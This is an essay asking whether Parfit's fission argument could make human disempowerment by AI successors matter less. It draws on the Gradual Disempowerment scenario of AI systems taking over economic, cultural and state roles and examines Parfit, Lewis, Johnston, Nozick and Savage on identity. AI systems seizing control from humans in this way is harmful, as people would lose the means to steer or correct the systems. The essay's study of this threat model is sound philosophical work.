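# If Humanity Divided into Human and AI Branches: Parfit's Fission Argument and the Standing of Disempowered Humans

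## Survival, connectedness and disempowerment

AI researchers discuss a possible future in which AI systems run the world and humans live on without influence. The systems manage the firms, draft and apply the laws, do the science and write most of the books. They learned from human records and carry forward human languages, mathematics, music and much of the human moral outlook. Several billion humans live alongside them. They have food, housing and good medicine, and they hold elections that have almost no effect. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a similar scenario set in 2040, in which people have plenty of money and charming AI companions but find that they have no real power to do anything.

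Many would call the disempowerment of humans a catastrophe for humanity. On a less gloomy view, if the AI systems are close enough to the humanity that made them, perhaps humanity has divided into two lines of continuation, or branches, and one of them is doing very well. Philosophers call such a division fission, in which one thing becomes two or more later things, each continuous with it in the way that ordinarily makes for survival. The human branch would be the biological humans who live on after AI successors exist, together with their descendants. The AI branch would be those successors and whatever successors they make. In *Personal Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1971) argued that a person who divided into two people would have a prospect about as good as ordinary survival, and his argument might seem to apply to humanity too. Would a flourishing AI branch make it matter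 less that the human branch had lost its power?

### Identity, connectedness and continuity

Parfit's argument depends on distinguishing two things that nearly always go together: being the same person, and having a mind that carries on from an earlier one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, someone points to a child in an old class photograph and says "That's me." She means that she and the child are the same person, however little they now resemble each other. This relation is called numerical identity, and nothing can be numerically identical to two different things. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) contrasts it with exact likeness: two white billiard balls may be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a ball painted red is still the same ball even though it no longer looks the same. Ordinary speech uses "the same" for both relations.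 "She is not the same person since the accident" is a remark about character, and it presupposes that the person who had the accident still exists. Saying that humanity will no longer be the same after AI is usually a remark about character too, and it leaves open whether humanity goes on.

Psychological connectedness consists of particular direct links between a mind at one time and a mind at another. If a woman decides in the evening to phone her brother and does so the next morning, one such link runs from her intention to her act. Remembering an experience, continuing to hold a belief and keeping a character trait are also links. These links do not depend on waking thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of what a person believes on waking she also believed while asleep, and she believes it now because she believed it then.

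Direct psychological connections fade over time, but psychological continuity outlasts them because it requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age, she remembers her law career but nothing of her youth. The old woman has no direct memory of being the student, but a chain of memories links them through the lawyer.

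Each link in the chain must be a strong connection, and Parfit proposed that connectedness is strong when the number of direct connections over any day is at least half the number that hold in the lives of nearly all actual people. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, repeats a complaint that nothing seems special about a half, and adds that a fixed threshold suits identity, which either holds or does not, better than it suits a basis for concern. Given some such threshold, continuity can be defined between stages, where a stage is a person at one time. An earlier stage *x* is continuous with a later stage *y* if *x* is strongly connected to *y*, or if there are stages *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ such that *x* is strongly connected to *z*₁, each *z* to the next, and *z*ₙ to *y*. The chain has to run in one direction of time. So if a person divides, each of the two resulting people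 is continuous with the original, but this does not make them continuous with each other.

Relation R is Parfit's name for psychological connectedness, or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. For example, someone who wakes on Monday remembers Sunday and still has Sunday's plans because her brain continued to exist through the night. Philosophers disagree about which other causes would count. On the narrowest view, only the normal cause does. Parfit thought that any cause would be enough for what matters, and he compared this to having artificial eyes that send signals down the optic nerve. A person with such eyes may not strictly see, but what she has is just as good as seeing.

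Gustafsson thinks this is too generous. Some sleeping pills wipe out memory of the last half hour before sleep. If only memory counts and the chain of memories must run in one direction through time, nothing links the person awake during that half hour to the person who wakes the next morning. She would then have no more reason for special concern about the morning than if the pill were poison, which is absurd. If the chain may instead run back to the evening before the pill and then forward to the morning, the two people who result from a division are also continuous with each other, through their common original. Each should then feel about the other's future as about their own, which is also hard to believe. Gustafsson argues that even if beliefs and desires count alongside memory, a plausible account must still require a physically continuous brain. The dispute matters more for AI successors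 than for most of the people in Parfit's examples, because no human brain continues in the AIs. Anyone who compares humanity's future to fission has to hold either that Gustafsson is wrong or that humanity, which never had a single brain, does not need this physical continuity.

Connectedness has degrees because it depends on how many direct links hold. A person today may have several thousand links to herself yesterday but far fewer to herself twenty years ago, and one can imagine a case with only one. Numerical identity has no degrees, since *x* and *y* are either one thing or two. Identity is also transitive, so if *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*. Direct memory is not transitive, as the library fine shows. If direct memory were the same relation as identity, the old woman would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the student, yet the old woman would not be the student, which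 is impossible.

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit held that the question "Will that be me?" has no answer in some imagined cases, such as an operation that replaces half of someone's cells with duplicates. This is different from saying that the answer is "partly".

Connectedness fades over long stretches of time. Parfit imagined beings much like humans who reproduce by dividing. The first of them is as close to each of the two beings it divides into as a person today is to herself tomorrow. Four divisions later there may be no direct links left, although the chain of continuity is unbroken. Parfit compared this distance to that between himself and his great-great-grandson. Connectedness would presumably fade in the same way if AI successors made successors of their own, so the first generation might be strongly connected to present humanity and the hundredth hardly at all.

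### What matters in survival

People care about the well-being of others, but most feel a special concern for their own. What matters in survival is the relation to a future person that gives one reason for this special concern. The natural view is that this relation is identity, so a woman has reason to dread tomorrow's operation because she will be the patient. Parfit's view is that it is relation R. The choice between these views makes little difference in actual lives, because a person has relation R to only one person at any later time and is identical with that person. If a person divided, she could have relation R to both resulting people, but she could not be identical with both, because they would be two different people.

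Some philosophers defend the natural answer. In *Why Should One Care About One's Own Future?*, Bugnon and Nida-Rümelin argue that because bad experiences are intrinsically bad for the subject who has them, each subject has a special kind of reason to avoid having them in future. On a view like theirs, comparing humanity to a dividing person may offer no reassurance, because the dividing person gets none either.

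The phrase "what matters" can mean the future that one has reason to care about as one's own, or the future that is good. Parfit meant the first. He was asking what makes survival matter "whether it will be good or bad". Even a man who will spend tomorrow in agony has every reason for special concern about tomorrow. A stranger's happy year is good, but it gives him no reason for that kind of concern.

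Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that Parfit slid from one reading to the other. Parfit had claimed that connectedness matters in its own right, and not only continuity, because people mind losing their memories and do not want their lives to fall into unrelated episodes. Steuwer agrees that they mind, but tests the claim with Alzheimer's disease, which can remove connectedness while leaving continuity in place. If a woman learns that she will develop the disease and that someone will then torture her, Parfit's claim implies that she should be less horrified than if she were going to stay well, and should react more as she would to news about a stranger. Steuwer sees no reason why she should. On his account, people want their future to contain connectedness, but losing it does not end their concern for the person who has lost it, just as parents who want their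 children to succeed go on loving the ones who fail.

The example is strong, but it may prove less than it seems to. The woman with Alzheimer's is still the same human being in the same body, and a follower of Parfit could say that the horror comes from the habit of caring about identity, which Parfit wanted to question.

The claim that the AI branch flourishes concerns how good the future is, while the claim that it is strongly connected to present humanity concerns whose future it is. Either could be true without the other, since a civilisation that owed nothing to humans might flourish, and AI successors very close to humans might be wretched. The fission argument bears only on whose future it is. Parfit was writing about a person's concern for her own life, whereas people who care what becomes of humanity in a thousand years do not expect to be there. The argument therefore extends to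 humanity only if there is a concern for humanity's future as *ours* that plays the same role for humanity as self-concern plays for a person.

### Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the idea that humans might lose their influence without a war or a coup. Kulveit and colleagues call humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They trace human influence through the economy, culture and the state. People steer the economy by what they buy and the work they do. In the United States, their purchases account for roughly 70 per cent of spending, and their work for roughly 60 per cent of income. People also decide which ideas and customs spread, and states need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of this influence, and with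 it of influence over the future. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause this loss as machines take over these roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes that mechanism.

Disempowered people can still be wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep considerable wealth, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while human labour's share of national income falls towards zero. The state might work better than it does now, with less crime and petty corruption, and citizens might still vote, but they would have lost the means to steer or resist it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists reach wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Absolute disempowerment is harsher, because people struggle to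 obtain basic necessities in an economy that is rich by every usual measure.

Disempowerment is also distinct from extinction. Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly lead to extinction, since people without influence may be unable to secure the land and energy they need to live, but extinction would come later and have further causes. The world described at the outset involves only relative disempowerment, and its people live comfortably. Adding hunger and mass death would make it too easy to judge that world bad, for reasons that have little to do with power. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the comfortable case as an enormous loss of human potential, but that judgement needs a separate argument.

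### Two questions about the human branch

The question of whether a flourishing AI branch would make human disempowerment matter less mixes two questions. The first is whether people alive now would have reason to be content with such a future. The second is whether the humans living in that future would matter less, so that a loss to them would count for less than the same loss would if there were no AI branch.

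A person could answer yes to the question about contentment and no to the question about the later humans. The founder of a family firm may be content that one of her two children will carry it on, but it does not follow that the other child losing his home matters less.

Parfit believed that his view of persons should change morality. Critics of utilitarianism object that it adds up benefits and burdens across different people as though they fell within one life, where a hard year now can be worth it for a better one later. Parfit replied that if the unity of a single life is less deep than people suppose, it is less plausible that this unity is what makes such adding-up acceptable. Steuwer accepts all of Parfit's claims about identity and self-concern but denies that the moral conclusion follows. If Steuwer is right, the fission argument could fully establish what present people have reason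 to care about without settling the standing of the humans in the human branch. Parfit's moral conclusion would not settle it either. A morality that adds up benefits and burdens across people may let large gains to AI successors exceed human losses, but it does not make those losses smaller.

Both questions assume that the AI successors would be strongly connected to present humanity. This is a large assumption, made to give the argument its best chance. AI systems that had learned from everything humans ever wrote might still share few human aims, and it is not obvious what would count as a memory or an intention of humanity as a whole. Without a strong connection, the AI successors would be a different civilisation that had gained the power humans lost, rather than a second branch of humanity.

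## Parfit's argument that division is about as good as survival

In his 1971 paper, Parfit took the case of a person who divides from David Wiggins, who had imagined surgeons splitting a man's brain and putting each half in a new body. Wiggins had adapted it from Sydney Shoemaker, who had imagined surgeons transplanting a whole brain. Parfit's fullest treatment is in *What Happens When I Divide?*, a section of *Reasons and Persons*, where he called his version My Division. He led up to it with simpler operations, and his argument depends on what people are willing to say about them.

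### The operation

Suppose surgeons move a man's brain into the body of his identical twin, whose own brain has failed. The person who wakes up has the first man's memories and character. Parfit thought that the first man has received a new body, although he might seem to have donated his brain. Someone who gets a dead person's heart is the one who survives the operation, and getting a whole new body is only the extreme case of getting a new heart, new lungs and new arms.

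A person can also survive with half a brain. Many people have survived strokes or injuries that disabled one hemisphere, though some had to relearn how to speak or control both hands. Parfit supposed that each of his own hemispheres had the full range of abilities, so he would have nothing to relearn. If he would survive the transplant of his whole brain, and would survive losing half of it, then he would presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other.

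In My Division, Parfit imagines that both halves of his brain survive. He is one of identical triplets, and an accident has fatally injured his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Both patients wake up believing that they are Parfit, and both have his character and seem to remember his life. These two people are usually called Lefty and Righty.

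Parfit expected the operation to remain impossible, because surgeons will probably never learn to divide the lower brain without damaging it. He regarded this as a technical obstacle that does not affect the argument. Splitting one person's consciousness into two streams might have been impossible in principle, but he believed that it had already happened. To treat epilepsy, surgeons had cut the bridge between some patients' hemispheres, and Roger Sperry, who studied such patients, described the result as "two separate spheres of consciousness".

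### Does the original person survive?

Parfit considered four answers: he does not survive, he survives as Lefty, he survives as Righty, or he survives as both.

It is hard to see why Parfit would not survive My Division. If the transplant into Righty's body had failed, Parfit would have woken up as Lefty. In My Division, that transplant works too. Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Lefty has the same half-brain and the same memories whether or not Righty also wakes up, so the second success does not seem to make the first any less of a success.

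Two successes can amount to a failure when success requires being the only one to succeed. If two runners tie for first, neither is the sole winner. Numerical identity is exclusive in the same way, because one person cannot be two people. Parfit's question therefore does not show that he is identical with anybody after the operation, but it does make it hard to believe that the second transplant has turned survival into something as bad as death.

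Parfit does not seem to survive as just one of the two people, because Lefty and Righty start out exactly alike, with similar halves of the same brain, and nothing seems able to make him one rather than the other. Even if he were one of them, nobody could discover which. Both would sincerely claim to be him, and even the one who was right would have no grounds for trusting his conviction. Someone who believes in an indivisible soul can say that it went to one of the bodies, perhaps at random. Parfit thought that such souls might have existed but that there is no good evidence for them.

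Parfit gave more attention to the answer that he survives as both. On one version of this answer, Lefty and Righty are a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. This is not absurd. Parfit imagined disconnecting his hemispheres during an exam, working on a problem in two ways at once, and then reuniting his mind to write up the better result. It would be natural to say that he had done both calculations. But in that case he has only one body and his mind soon reunites. Lefty and Righty could live at opposite ends of the earth and change so much that they would not recognise each other when they met to play tennis. Anyone who holds that they are one person has to say that he is playing against himself without knowing it.

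In another version, Lefty and Righty are two people who together make up Parfit, just as the Pope's three crowns together make up one crown. Parfit pointed out that if they fought a duel, three people would seem to be fighting, and a fatal shot would be both a murder and a suicide. He concluded that all such accounts distort the concept of a person too much.

Parfit himself thought the four answers were different descriptions of the same outcome. Two people will wake up, each with half of his brain and full psychological continuity with him, and he held that anyone who knows this knows everything about the outcome. He compared it to the split of the French Socialist Party in 1881. A historian who knew all about the split could still ask whether the old party had ceased to exist or had carried on as one of the new ones, but the question would be about how to describe what happened. If people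 want a description of My Division, he thought the best one is that neither Lefty nor Righty is Parfit, because picking one would be arbitrary and he cannot be both.

*Parfit on Division*, a critical paper, objects that Parfit left out some answers. It may be indeterminate whether the original person is Lefty or Righty, or whether he exists at all, and the paper recommends leaving the matter there until someone gives a reason for deciding it. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) largely accepts this. He writes that the question has no true answer, and that if people choose to make the concept of a person more precise, "neither" is only the most convenient way to do so.

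### Why division is not like death

Parfit thought it would be irrational to dread the operation almost as much as death. He should dread it that much if identity is what matters in survival and neither Lefty nor Righty is him. But his relation to Lefty is the same as it would have been if only Lefty had woken up, and in that case he would have survived. The relation therefore lacks nothing that matters in survival, and the only thing that could be wrong is that he has it to Righty as well.

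Parfit compared someone who dreads division to a person who hears of a drug that would double his years of life and regards taking it as death. Division also doubles the years, but the extra years run concurrently with the others. Dying and dividing are different ways of losing one's identity, and to treat them alike is "to confuse two with zero".

Parfit put the same point as a sum. Take relation R and add uniqueness, meaning that R holds with only one future person. The result is personal identity:

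personal identity = relation R + uniqueness

Division preserves R but not uniqueness. Parfit granted that uniqueness might slightly raise or even lower the value of R, but he denied that it could supply most of that value, because his relation to Lefty is the same in itself whether or not Righty exists.

This is why he said "about as good" as ordinary survival. Division might be somewhat worse. Both men would want to write the book Parfit had planned, but it would be pointless for both to write it. The woman he loves would presumably love them both, but could not give each her undivided attention. Division might also be somewhat better. If Parfit had wanted to be a novelist and a philosopher, each man could take up one career and be glad of the other's success. In a note to an earlier paper he compared the drawbacks to those of marrying twice. Someone might think this isn't quite as good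 as marrying once, but it would be absurd to equate it with remaining single.

Parfit would also keep his ordinary influence over the future. Before the operation, he could decide that Lefty will roam the world and Righty will stay at home. Each would wake up with his plan and carry it out unless he changed his mind, as Parfit might have done without the operation. Parfit called such plans quasi-intentions, since the person who forms them is not the one who acts on them. He likewise said that Lefty and Righty quasi-remember his childhood.

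### The argument in its 1993 form

The philosopher Anthony Brueckner had objected that Parfit assumed from the start that relation R is what matters, although this was part of what he had to prove. Parfit replied by reducing the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The person who divides is not the same person as both Lefty and Righty.
2. His relation to Lefty has in it everything that matters in survival, and so does his relation to Righty.
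3. So what matters in survival is not identity.

Premise 1 follows from the logic of identity, given that Lefty and Righty are two people. Premise 2 rests on the operation in which surgeons transplant one half of Parfit's brain and destroy the other. Parfit would survive that operation, and his relation to the survivor would be intrinsically the same as his relation to Lefty. The conclusion follows because, if identity were what matters, a relation that contains everything that matters would have to include identity.

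Neither premise mentions relation R. Parfit pointed out that someone could accept the argument and hold that R matters only when it has its normal cause, the continued existence of enough of the brain. My Division meets that condition, since Lefty and Righty each have half of the original brain. Someone could even accept the argument and hold that R does not matter at all. According to Peter Unger, all that matters is that enough of the brain survives to support minimal mental functioning. Lefty and Righty both meet that condition too, although Unger regrets the "loss of focus" that division brings. Parfit believed that R is what matters, whatever its cause, but he said that this argument neither requires nor supports that view.

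Parfit had argued less carefully in *Reasons and Persons* that since personal identity is just R plus uniqueness, and uniqueness is unimportant, R must be what matters. *Parfit on Division* points out that this conclusion depends on the account of identity one starts from. If being the same person consists in having the same brain, with no rival who also has it, then removing the condition about rivals leaves having the same brain, not R.

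Otsuka (2016) agrees with Parfit that a person about to divide can rationally anticipate the experiences of the resulting people, but denies this of a person whom a machine vaporises and replicates. On his view, the dividing person changes into somebody else, whereas the vaporised person is merely replaced. One can therefore accept Parfit's claim about division without accepting that psychological continuity with any cause is enough. Anyone who applies the argument to AI successors needs a further reason to think that humanity would be turning into them. My Division cannot provide that reason, because the psychological continuity in that case has its normal cause, the continued existence of the brain.

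### Lewis and the two people who were there all along

David Lewis agreed with Parfit that psychological continuity and connectedness (relation R) are what matter, but he also wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity is what matters. He thought Parfit had found a conflict only by comparing relations between different kinds of thing. *Survival and Identity*, a chapter of course notes named after Lewis's paper, explains that R holds between stages, while identity holds between whole persons, who last for decades and have stages as parts. Lewis therefore compared R with what he called the I-relation, which holds between two stages when they belong to the same person.

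Lewis then defined a person as a maximal collection of stages that all have relation R to one another. "Maximal" means that no stage outside the collection has R to every stage in it. If someone was born in 1970, her stages since 2000 all have R to one another, but they do not make up a person because they leave out her earlier stages.

Call the stage before the operation *S*, Lefty's later stage *S*₁ and Righty's later stage *S*₂. *S* has relation R to both later stages, but these do not have it to each other. There are therefore two maximal collections:

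- *C*₁, made up of *S* and *S*₁
- *C*₂, made up of *S* and *S*₂

So on Lewis's view there were two people before the operation as well as after it. They shared a body and all their stages until the surgeons separated them, much as two roads may share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. Most people would count one person in the hospital bed, and Lewis allowed this, because for everyday purposes we count people as one while they share their stages. Since there were two people from the beginning, nobody has to be identical with both Lefty and Righty.

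*Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (Parfit, 1976) replied that the conflict remains. Let *C*₁ be the person who will wake up first, and let *S* be *C*₁'s stage before the operation. *S* has relation R to *S*₂, so if R is what matters in survival, *S*₂ contains what matters in the survival of *C*₁. But *S*₂ belongs to *C*₂, who is somebody else. Lewis can answer that *S* and *S*₂ both belong to one person, *C*₂. Parfit asked, "But isn't this the wrong person?", because the argument concerned the survival of *C*₁.

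Lewis had shown that two stages are R-related exactly when both belong to the same person. To make R and identity agree about what matters to *C*₁, he needed to show that every stage R-related to *C*₁'s present stage belongs to *C*₁. This is false in a division. A description such as "the one who will wake up first" can single out *C*₁ before the operation, which answers the possible objection that nobody could do so.

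Parfit also found it odd to count two people because of what will happen later. He compared this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

Parfit seems to me to have the better of this exchange, but Lewis also thought that division preserves what matters. Even if Lewis was right, and Parfit therefore failed to separate what matters from identity, a person about to divide would have no more reason to fear the operation.

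### What ordinary people say

Lewis wanted to respect common sense, and Parfit rejected the answer that a person who divides survives as both resulting people, because it distorts the ordinary concept of a person. Both philosophers relied on beliefs about how people ordinarily think. Weaver and Turri tested one of these beliefs in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, that people think one person cannot be in two places at once.

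One of their six experiments resembled My Division. They recruited 101 people in the United States online and gave each person one of two stories about Derek, whose body is wasting away while his brain stays healthy. In the double version, doctors grow two bodies from his DNA and put half of his brain into each. One patient wakes up and hugs Derek's wife, and the other wakes up in another room and hugs Derek's mother. In the single version, doctors transplant one half and keep the other half in a tank, and Derek's daughter greets his mother instead.

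Of those who read the double version, 73 per cent chose "Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother" as the best description of events. When asked where Derek was at the end, 51 per cent said he was in both recovery rooms, compared with 6 per cent of those who read the single version. Stories about teletransportation gave similar results. In one, with 154 participants, figures step out of machines on Venus and Mars to fetch Derek's shirt and trousers. About 80 per cent said that Derek had fetched both, and whether the figures stayed for a second, an hour or a week made no difference.

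These answers may not have been about numerical identity. At least a fifth of readers of the double transplant story said that Derek hugged both women but did not put him in both rooms. They may have been following the characters, who greet the two patients as husband and son. Weaver and Turri removed such cues from a later teletransportation story, and most people still put Derek on both planets. *One but not the same* (2022) raises a more general worry about such experiments, which is that "same person" has several uses in ordinary English. This affects readers' ratings of whether both women in the double transplant story were hugging the same person, which averaged 3.82 on a six-point scale, not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5. The ambiguity is less of a problem for the question about who hugged whom, which did not use the phrase.

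Even if participants did mean numerical identity, Lefty and Righty cannot both be Derek unless they are the same person as each other, whatever the survey found. But the results suggest that people do not react to division as they would to a death, which is what Parfit would have hoped. They only weakly support premise 2, since the published results do not cover whether Derek had reason to look forward to the operation. Weaver and Turri did ask whether it was important that the man hugging Derek's wife was Derek and not just someone very similar, but left out the answers at a reviewer's request.

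### If identity is only indeterminate

Mark Johnston accepts that the original person's relation to Lefty and to Righty would contain what matters, but he denies that this shows anything about identity. In his view, it is indeterminate whether the original person is Lefty and indeterminate whether the original person is Righty. Parfit would need the relation to be definitely not identity to conclude that identity is not what matters.

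Parfit found the distinction implausible. Johnston has to hold that it matters a great deal whether a future person would definitely not be me, but not whether he would definitely be me. "If it would matter greatly if I would be determinately dead", Parfit asked, why would it not matter that I was no longer determinately alive? He also restated the argument so that it does not require that he would definitely not be Lefty. If his relation to Lefty contains what matters, and whether that relation is identity is an empty question, identity can hardly be what matters.

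*Parfit on Division* defends a position close to Johnston's with the example of Elizabeth, who loves elephants and is also fond of Gumbo, a borderline elephant. If zoologists later tighten the definition to exclude Gumbo and she stays fond of him, it does not follow that her concern was never for elephants. She may have cared about him precisely because he was more or less an elephant. In the same way, a person may care about Lefty and Righty because each is more or less herself.

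The example shows that concern can extend to borderline cases without changing its object, but it fits My Division badly. Elizabeth would presumably care about Gumbo somewhat less than about a clear case, and in the paper she "sort of" cares about him. Parfit claims that the original person has as much reason to care about Lefty as he would if Lefty were the only survivor and definitely him. If Parfit is right, the doubt about identity makes no difference to the concern, and it is hard to see how identity could be its basis.

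Johnston also holds that division has no implications for what is valuable in the actual world, so identity might still matter in ordinary life whatever is true of Lefty and Righty. *Johnston on fission* (2004) disputes both this view and his claim that identity is indeterminate. If Johnston is right about the actual world, Parfit's argument would be of little use to anyone thinking about a real division, whether of a person or of humanity.

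### Life trajectories

Lewis and Johnston both accept premise 2. Savage (2019) rejects it in *What Matters in Survival*. Savage agrees with Parfit that identity is not what matters, but argues that what does matter can be preserved only in a single successor. The argument begins with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user endless pleasant illusions. Someone inside it would be psychologically continuous with the person who went in, yet Savage thinks many of us would be repelled by it because we would lose what we want in survival. Savage's explanation is that a person survives only if her "life trajectory", her path through the world outside her mind, continues.

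A life trajectory includes facts that, once true of a person, stay true of her. Savage's examples are being her father's second-born child and being the sole author of a certain paper. A successor who is not identical with her cannot have written the paper, so Savage requires only a quasi-property, modelled on Parfit's quasi-memories. The successor must be able to relate to the world just as the author did and would have continued to. For instance, other people must recognise him as the author, and he must seem to remember writing the paper and think of it as his own. The test is whether he could have been its author in a world where the original person had never existed.

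One successor could pass this test, but Lefty and Righty cannot both pass it, because a paper cannot have two sole authors. At most they could have been co-authors, and a co-author remembers writing only parts of a paper and shares the credit. So neither continues the original life trajectory, and the person who divided does not get what matters.

Parfit could reply that this is the problem of the unwritten book again. Sharing the credit for a paper may be a real loss, but it seems a small one next to death. Savage anticipates this reply and argues that the difference is metaphysical, because such properties partly make up a life trajectory. But this only helps if the theory is right about what matters, and My Division was supposed to test such theories. Savage admits that the theory guarantees from the start that division fails, but responds that such permanent properties are a more basic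 idea than surviving division, so "if anyone is begging the question", it is Parfit's side.

I do not find this convincing. The experience machine may show that a person needs contact with the real world, but Lefty and Righty have that. They lack exclusive possession of a past, but our horror at the machine has nothing to do with sharing. The theory also makes what Lefty has depend on whether Righty wakes up. This conflicts with the intrinsicness principle, the claim that whether a relation contains what matters depends only on the two things it relates. Savage accepts the conflict and argues that the principle is plausible for identity but need not hold for what matters.

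### What the argument would establish

If the argument is sound, a person about to divide has a prospect about as good as ordinary survival. This conclusion leaves open how good ordinary survival is. Parfit considered the Extreme Claim, that if personal identity just consists in physical and psychological continuity, nobody has reason for special concern about her own future. Someone who accepts this claim can agree that division is as good as ordinary survival but hold that neither gives her a reason for special concern. Parfit preferred the Moderate Claim, that relation R does give such a reason, but he admitted that he had found no argument to refute either claim.

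The comparison also concerns an operation that goes well for everyone. Lefty and Righty are both healthy and free to live as they like, and the drug that doubles a person's years is attractive only if the years are good ones. Premise 2 would be just as true if Righty woke up in constant pain. Parfit would still have reason to care about Righty's future, and the premise does not imply that Lefty's good fortune would make the pain matter less. Parfit did describe a division in which one branch does badly, the Branch-Line Case, where his replica is safe on Mars while he is about to die on Earth, but My Division does not settle how to judge that case.

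If an argument of this kind were sound for humanity, it would give present people a reason not to regard division as the end of humanity, provided that the AI branch was strongly connected to them and both branches flourished. It is unclear whether a human branch that had lost its power would be flourishing.

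## What would count as humanity dividing in two

Parfit could describe My Division quickly because people know roughly what a person is and what surgeons would have to do to divide one. A division of humanity is harder to describe. If AI systems came to run the world while humans lived on beside them, humanity might have divided, or it might have remained undivided and simply made something new.

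### Conditions for a fission

Let *H* be humanity now, considered as a civilisation, which means people together with the knowledge, institutions and projects they hand on. *H* divides into *A* and *B* if four things are true:

1. There is one civilisation now, *H*.
2. At some later time there are two civilisations, *A* and *B*, and neither is part of the other.
3. *A* and *B* are each strongly connected to *H*, and they have the features that connect them to *H* because *H* had those features.
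4. If *B* had never existed, humanity would have survived as *A*, and if *A* had never existed, humanity would have survived as *B*.

The comfortable world described at the outset may not contain two civilisations. Its humans and AI systems share an economy, a legal system and most of their books, and a country with a ruling class and a powerless class is still one country. A dependent group can still have a society of its own. An article on the far future in The Conversation compares humans living among software minds to the Amish, whose way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects. But the Amish run their own farms and churches. The less humans ran for themselves, the more they would look like a powerless class within a single civilisation, so complete disempowerment would weaken the case for calling them a separate branch.

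*H* would be connected to a later civilisation by things like a language people still speak, a law still in force or a theory scientists still accept. A rule modelled on Parfit's threshold for persons might require half as many connections as usually hold between humanity and itself a generation later. Nobody knows how to count these connections. Anyone who tried would have to decide, for instance, whether an AI system that can recite every psalm has kept a religion going or only kept a record of it. The cause matters too, because a civilisation on a distant planet that happened to have Euclid's geometry would not be continuing anything humans began.

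Strong connections with the right cause are not enough for survival. A daughter may have her mother's language, beliefs and even plans for the family firm, and have them because her mother did. Yet when the mother dies, nobody thinks the mother has literally survived as her daughter. The conditions therefore include the lone-survivor test, which requires that each line would have been enough for survival if it had been the only one.

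The human branch passes the test easily, because if nobody had ever built AI, the people of 2300 would be humanity. The AI branch passes only if humanity would have survived had every human died and the AI systems carried on, and many people would deny that. Parfit's starting point was easier to accept, because most people agree that a man could survive having only one half of his brain transplanted. Anyone who says that humanity has divided already assumes that it could survive through AI systems alone, so they cannot use the fission argument to prove it.

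### Replacement, budding and merger

In a replacement, only one line is left. If every human died and AI successors carried on, humanity would not have divided, whether or not it had survived in them. But humans and their successors might coexist for a while first, which would blur the boundary between replacement and division. Robert Nozick (1981), in *Personal Identity through Time*, imagined surgeons moving half of an ill man's brain into a new body while his old body stays alive for a time. Nozick thought the man could still be the person in the new body if the old one lasted one more minute, but that if it lasted three years, he would die when it did and the person in the new body would be only a duplicate.

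Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If the last of them died a century after AI successors took over, that century might be more like Nozick's minute than his three years. Kulveit and colleagues fear that disempowerment could lead to extinction. If it did, a future that looked like fission to the people living in it might turn out to have been a slow replacement.

In budding, the original continues to exist and produces something new. A hydra, a small freshwater animal, grows a bud that drops off and lives separately, while the parent survives. Corinth was still Corinth after it sent out the settlers who founded Syracuse. If AI successors are humanity's offspring in this sense, then humanity is the human branch, and if that branch is disempowered, so is humanity.

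Merger is the reverse of division. If people linked their brains to AI systems so thoroughly that nobody could find a boundary between them, there would be a single successor civilisation and no separate human branch to lose power. Two branches could also merge after a period apart, much as Parfit imagined reuniting his hemispheres after an exam.

### No human being divides

The main difficulty for the comparison with My Division is that nobody's brain or body splits when AI successors appear. A woman in Lagos goes on living her own life, and no AI system has apparent memories of it. She therefore can't look forward to an AI system's life in the way Parfit could look forward to Lefty's and Righty's.

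A group can split even if none of its members do. When Czechoslovakia split at the end of 1992, none of its citizens did. Groups usually divide because some members go one way and some another. Humanity's case is different, because all of its members would go to the human branch and none to the AI branch.

Brain emulation, a speculative technology, could change this. The article in The Conversation describes it as scanning a brain at the level of its cells and building an equivalent network in a computer. If millions of people had their brains emulated and also lived on in their bodies, the software side would contain minds related to earlier humans somewhat as Righty is related to Parfit. AI systems that had merely learned from human records would not be related to earlier humans in this way.

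A defender of the AI branch can reply that humanity already survives the replacement of all its members every century or so. New members are born to existing ones and grow up among them. AI systems also learn what they know from earlier members, but they don't descend from them. Adoption shows that a child can belong fully to a family without descending from it, though every adopted child so far has been human.

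The human branch also has the families, but the AI branch could end up with the institutions. An institution can outlast the people who staff it, as a court does when a new judge replaces an old one. If AI systems took over one post after another, the courts, firms and ministries might continue without a break while the people who used to run them lived elsewhere. The human branch would then have only whatever clubs, churches and councils humans still ran.

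### Nozick's closest continuer

Gradual disempowerment resembles the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, with humans in the place of the planks. The owner of a wooden ship replaces all its planks, one at a time. Someone else stores the old planks and then builds a ship from them to the same plan. The puzzle is which of the two is the original ship, since the repaired one has an unbroken history and the rebuilt one has the original parts.

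According to Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a later thing is the same as an earlier one only if it continues the earlier one more closely than anything else does, and closely enough for a thing of its kind. One thing continues another when its features grow out of the other's, so resemblance alone is not enough. The theory does not specify which features count or how much weight each has. If unbroken history and original parts count equally, the two ships tie and neither is the original, although either would have been if the other had not existed.

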